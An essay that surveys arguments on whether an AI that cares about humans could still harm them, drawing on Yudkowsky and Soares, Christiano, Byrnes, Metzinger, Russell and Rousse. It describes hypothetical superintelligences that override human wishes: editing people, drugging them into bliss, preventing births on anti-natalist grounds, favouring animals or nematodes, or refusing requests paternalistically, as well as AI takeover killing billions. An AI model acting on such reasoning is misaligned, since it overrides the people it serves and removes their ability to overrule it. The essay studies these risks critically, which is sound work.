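In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even conservationists, who love nature, might rid it of child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites if they could. An AI might similarly want to edit us for reasons that seemed just as good to it.

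Keeping humans alive would take few resources, but that doesn't help with this problem, because an improved version of humanity might take up no more room than the existing one.

Christiano replied to Soares that this is a strange picture of kindness, because people who try to help some creatures and find that the creatures hate it usually try something else. He imagines a weaker species that can talk to us, waiting nervously for humans to arrive. If we had no reason to harm them and cared about them a little, we would probably ask what they wanted to do and let them do it. We wouldn't need a perfect theory of their welfare to see that they didn't want us to kill them or turn them into something else.

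Soares thinks that giving people what they want can also go badly. He asks what an AI should do for a baby, who has preferences but none about whether to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two AIs that care about what people want, as illustrations rather than predictions. One grants any wish within a small budget of energy and matter, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. The other governs people for ever by the values of the 2020s, even after they have outgrown them.

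The exchange made Soares a little more inclined to think that an AI with a random assortment of drives would keep existing humans and warp them in some way instead of killing them. Christiano had argued only that slight kindness made survival reasonably likely, and he still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions.

Christiano seems right that it isn't hard to avoid killing people if you ask them first, but an AI might care about people without being inclined to ask. In humans, caring how others feel and respecting what they want usually go together, so they are easy to mistake for the same thing.

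### Sympathy without respect

Byrnes thinks sympathy comes from its own reward in the brain. Sympathy makes people want others to feel good. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that a superintelligence with this motive alone would try to produce as much pleasure as possible. It might do so by "strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips", or by killing everyone and filling the universe with hedonium, the pleasure-producing matter in Bostrom's example.

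Human sympathy can also lead people to relieve others' unhappiness in ways those others might not want. *Social drives 1* gives the example of putting unhappy people, even those who had refused, into an experience machine, an imaginary device that would give them a pleasant but unreal life. Sympathy also gives people some reason to slip an antidepressant into a sad friend's drink, or to rescue someone from a struggle they find meaningful. Byrnes thinks sympathy contributed to lobotomies.

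Most people wouldn't drug a friend, however well the drug worked. Byrnes attributes this to the desire for approval, which grows into pride in being a decent person and respect for what other people want. On his account, pride and respect usually outweigh sympathy when they conflict with it.

More sympathy can be worse. Overwhelmingly strong sympathy would override an AI's respect for people and lead to the heroin drips, while vanishingly weak sympathy would do nothing. Byrnes infers that some range in between should work, but nobody knows where it is. The right balance for a human might also be wrong for a superintelligence. No human has ever been able to make everybody blissful, so a person's respect for others only has to overcome the temptation to drug a friend or two.

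An AI that wanted to prevent suffering, and didn't care about pleasure, could reach an even worse conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that decides, out of kindness, that there should be no more people. Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, explains that people have built this AI to help them think about ethics, and that it may understand their values better than they do. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

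1. The most important thing is to minimise suffering.
2. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
3. It is therefore in the interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth not to exist.
4. Humans can't see this, because evolution has given them a powerful bias towards staying alive.

In the German version, Metzinger (2017) connects this bias with what Buddhist philosophers called the thirst for existence. The AI could act on its conclusion by preventing births, without killing anyone.

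The third step doesn't follow unless suffering is the only thing that matters. People who enjoy their lives would miss out on something by not existing, and most would say that this often makes up for the suffering. But they couldn't easily persuade Metzinger's AI, which already attributes their objection to a bias. An AI that respected only the wishes it considered rational could overrule us in the same way. For people to be safe, the AI would need to give weight to what they actually want, even when it thinks they are mistaken.

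### Errors in the moral circle

Respect and sympathy protect only the beings an AI applies them to. People already apply them too narrowly or too widely. Slaveholders were indifferent to the suffering of the people they enslaved. As an example of applying them too widely, Byrnes cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA because he believed it was sentient.

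People's moral circles also change. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. People also stop caring about beings they once cared about. An AI might begin with humans firmly inside its moral circle and later find reasons to move them out, especially if it spent most of its time with other AIs.

Compassion that extends to too many kinds of creatures could leave people with almost nothing. One of the AIs that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine decides that all living things count nearly equally, and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Nematodes outnumber us by tens of billions to one. Even if the AI gave each worm a billionth of the weight it gave a person, the worms' combined interests would outweigh ours.

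Correcting one error can make the other more likely. If developers make an AI cautious about leaving anyone out of its compassion, it will tend to include more things that feel nothing. If they make it strict about whom to include, it may exclude people who differ from its idea of a person, such as someone with severe brain damage or someone who has become partly digital.

### Compassion that counts animals

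An AI could also get the moral circle right and find that humans greatly harm others inside it. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food each year, about ten for every person alive. An essay on Singularity Weblog suggests that a superintelligence might regard this as a crime comparable to the Holocaust or the Atlantic slave trade. The essay also observes that most slaughterhouse workers don't enjoy the animals' suffering and most people who eat meat aren't sociopaths.

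Some people, such as Kateman (2024) in *The real AI nightmare*, want engineers to make AI benevolent towards all sentient beings, even where those beings' interests conflict with what is best for humans. Kateman thinks AI could otherwise spread our present disregard for other species in new and terrible ways.

If an AI with this kind of compassion compared only a world with humans and a world without them, it might decide that there would be less suffering without us. But a superintelligence could also make meat without animals or persuade people to eat something else, and its compassion would give it reason to prefer these options because humans can suffer too. We would be in more danger from an AI that had to act quickly, or one that cared less about people because it blamed them. Byrnes would design an AI without the drives that make humans enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights,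 so that it would not want to punish anyone.

A newsletter published by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on farm animal welfare, expresses doubt that AI will overturn our inconsistent morals, because current systems mostly reflect them. It also points out that the world is already rich enough to end factory farming many times over, but people choose not to. This makes a war on behalf of chickens less likely. It isn't very reassuring, though, because an AI that learned its morals from us would have learned that people can feel sorry for weaker creatures and still cage them for the taste of their meat.

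An AI that cared only about people, as Byrnes prefers, would be safer for humans than one with impartial compassion, because it wouldn't weigh other creatures' interests against ours. Byrnes thinks people mostly want animals treated well when they don't have to give anything up for it. But, as Kateman objects, animals would be worse off whenever people wanted something from them. Developers who chose this design would be accepting a morally worse outcome for animals to make people safer.

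### Care that makes people weaker

An AI could care about humans, want to keep them as they are, give them what they ask for, and still harm them by doing too much. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people might hand so much work to machines that they gradually lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation. He called this enfeeblement and compared its victims to "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He thought the remedy would have to be cultural as well as technical, with people continuing to value autonomy, agency and ability.

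Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could lose something more important than knowledge, which is the ability to care about things. By care, he means being involved enough in the world that some things matter to you more than others. He treats this as a set of skills that people have to practise:

- being open to something important that you weren't looking for, which is harder if an AI has already arranged your options as a dating app does
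- finding words for a vague concern, as women did with the term "sexual harassment", which helped them organise against it
- committing yourself to a person or project without knowing how it will turn out
- making requests and promises, and repairing things with people when one of you lets the other down

Out of kindness, an AI could choose your friends, write your apologies and settle your disagreements before you noticed them, and you might be grateful each time. Rousse worries that you would eventually have nothing left that you wanted to do. He argues that today's AI systems mostly cater to people by giving them what they ask for. He wants designers to aim for care instead, and to judge a system by whether it leaves people more able to work out what matters to them.

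Rousse's argument is philosophical, and he offers no measurements showing that these skills decline when people use AI. People who no longer have to do something often find something else to care about. Few people who own a washing machine miss scrubbing clothes. But unlike a washing machine, a superintelligence could take over the new activities as well.

Rousse takes his model of good care partly from the psychologist Alison Gopnik. She argues that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to make their own choices, rather than trying to produce a particular outcome. A parent who ties a child's shoelaces every morning gets them both out of the house sooner, but the child also has to learn to tie them. A superintelligence that cared for people this way would deliberately leave many things to us, even though it could do them better.

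It might also have to refuse some requests. Rousse also draws on the writer Brian Christian, who says that caregivers often act against what someone wants at the moment for the sake of their life as a whole. Rousse connects this with the difference between what people want and what they want to want. For example, a friend can help a smoker who is trying to quit by refusing to give them a cigarette.

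This kind of care is risky when the caregiver is far more powerful than the person it looks after. An AI that may refuse you a cigarette for your own good could use the same reasoning to keep you from playing a dangerous sport, practicing a religion or having children. Rousse says ethical care also requires accountability and freedom from domination. A superintelligence wouldn't meet those requirements if people couldn't overrule it or leave its care, however kindly it treated them.
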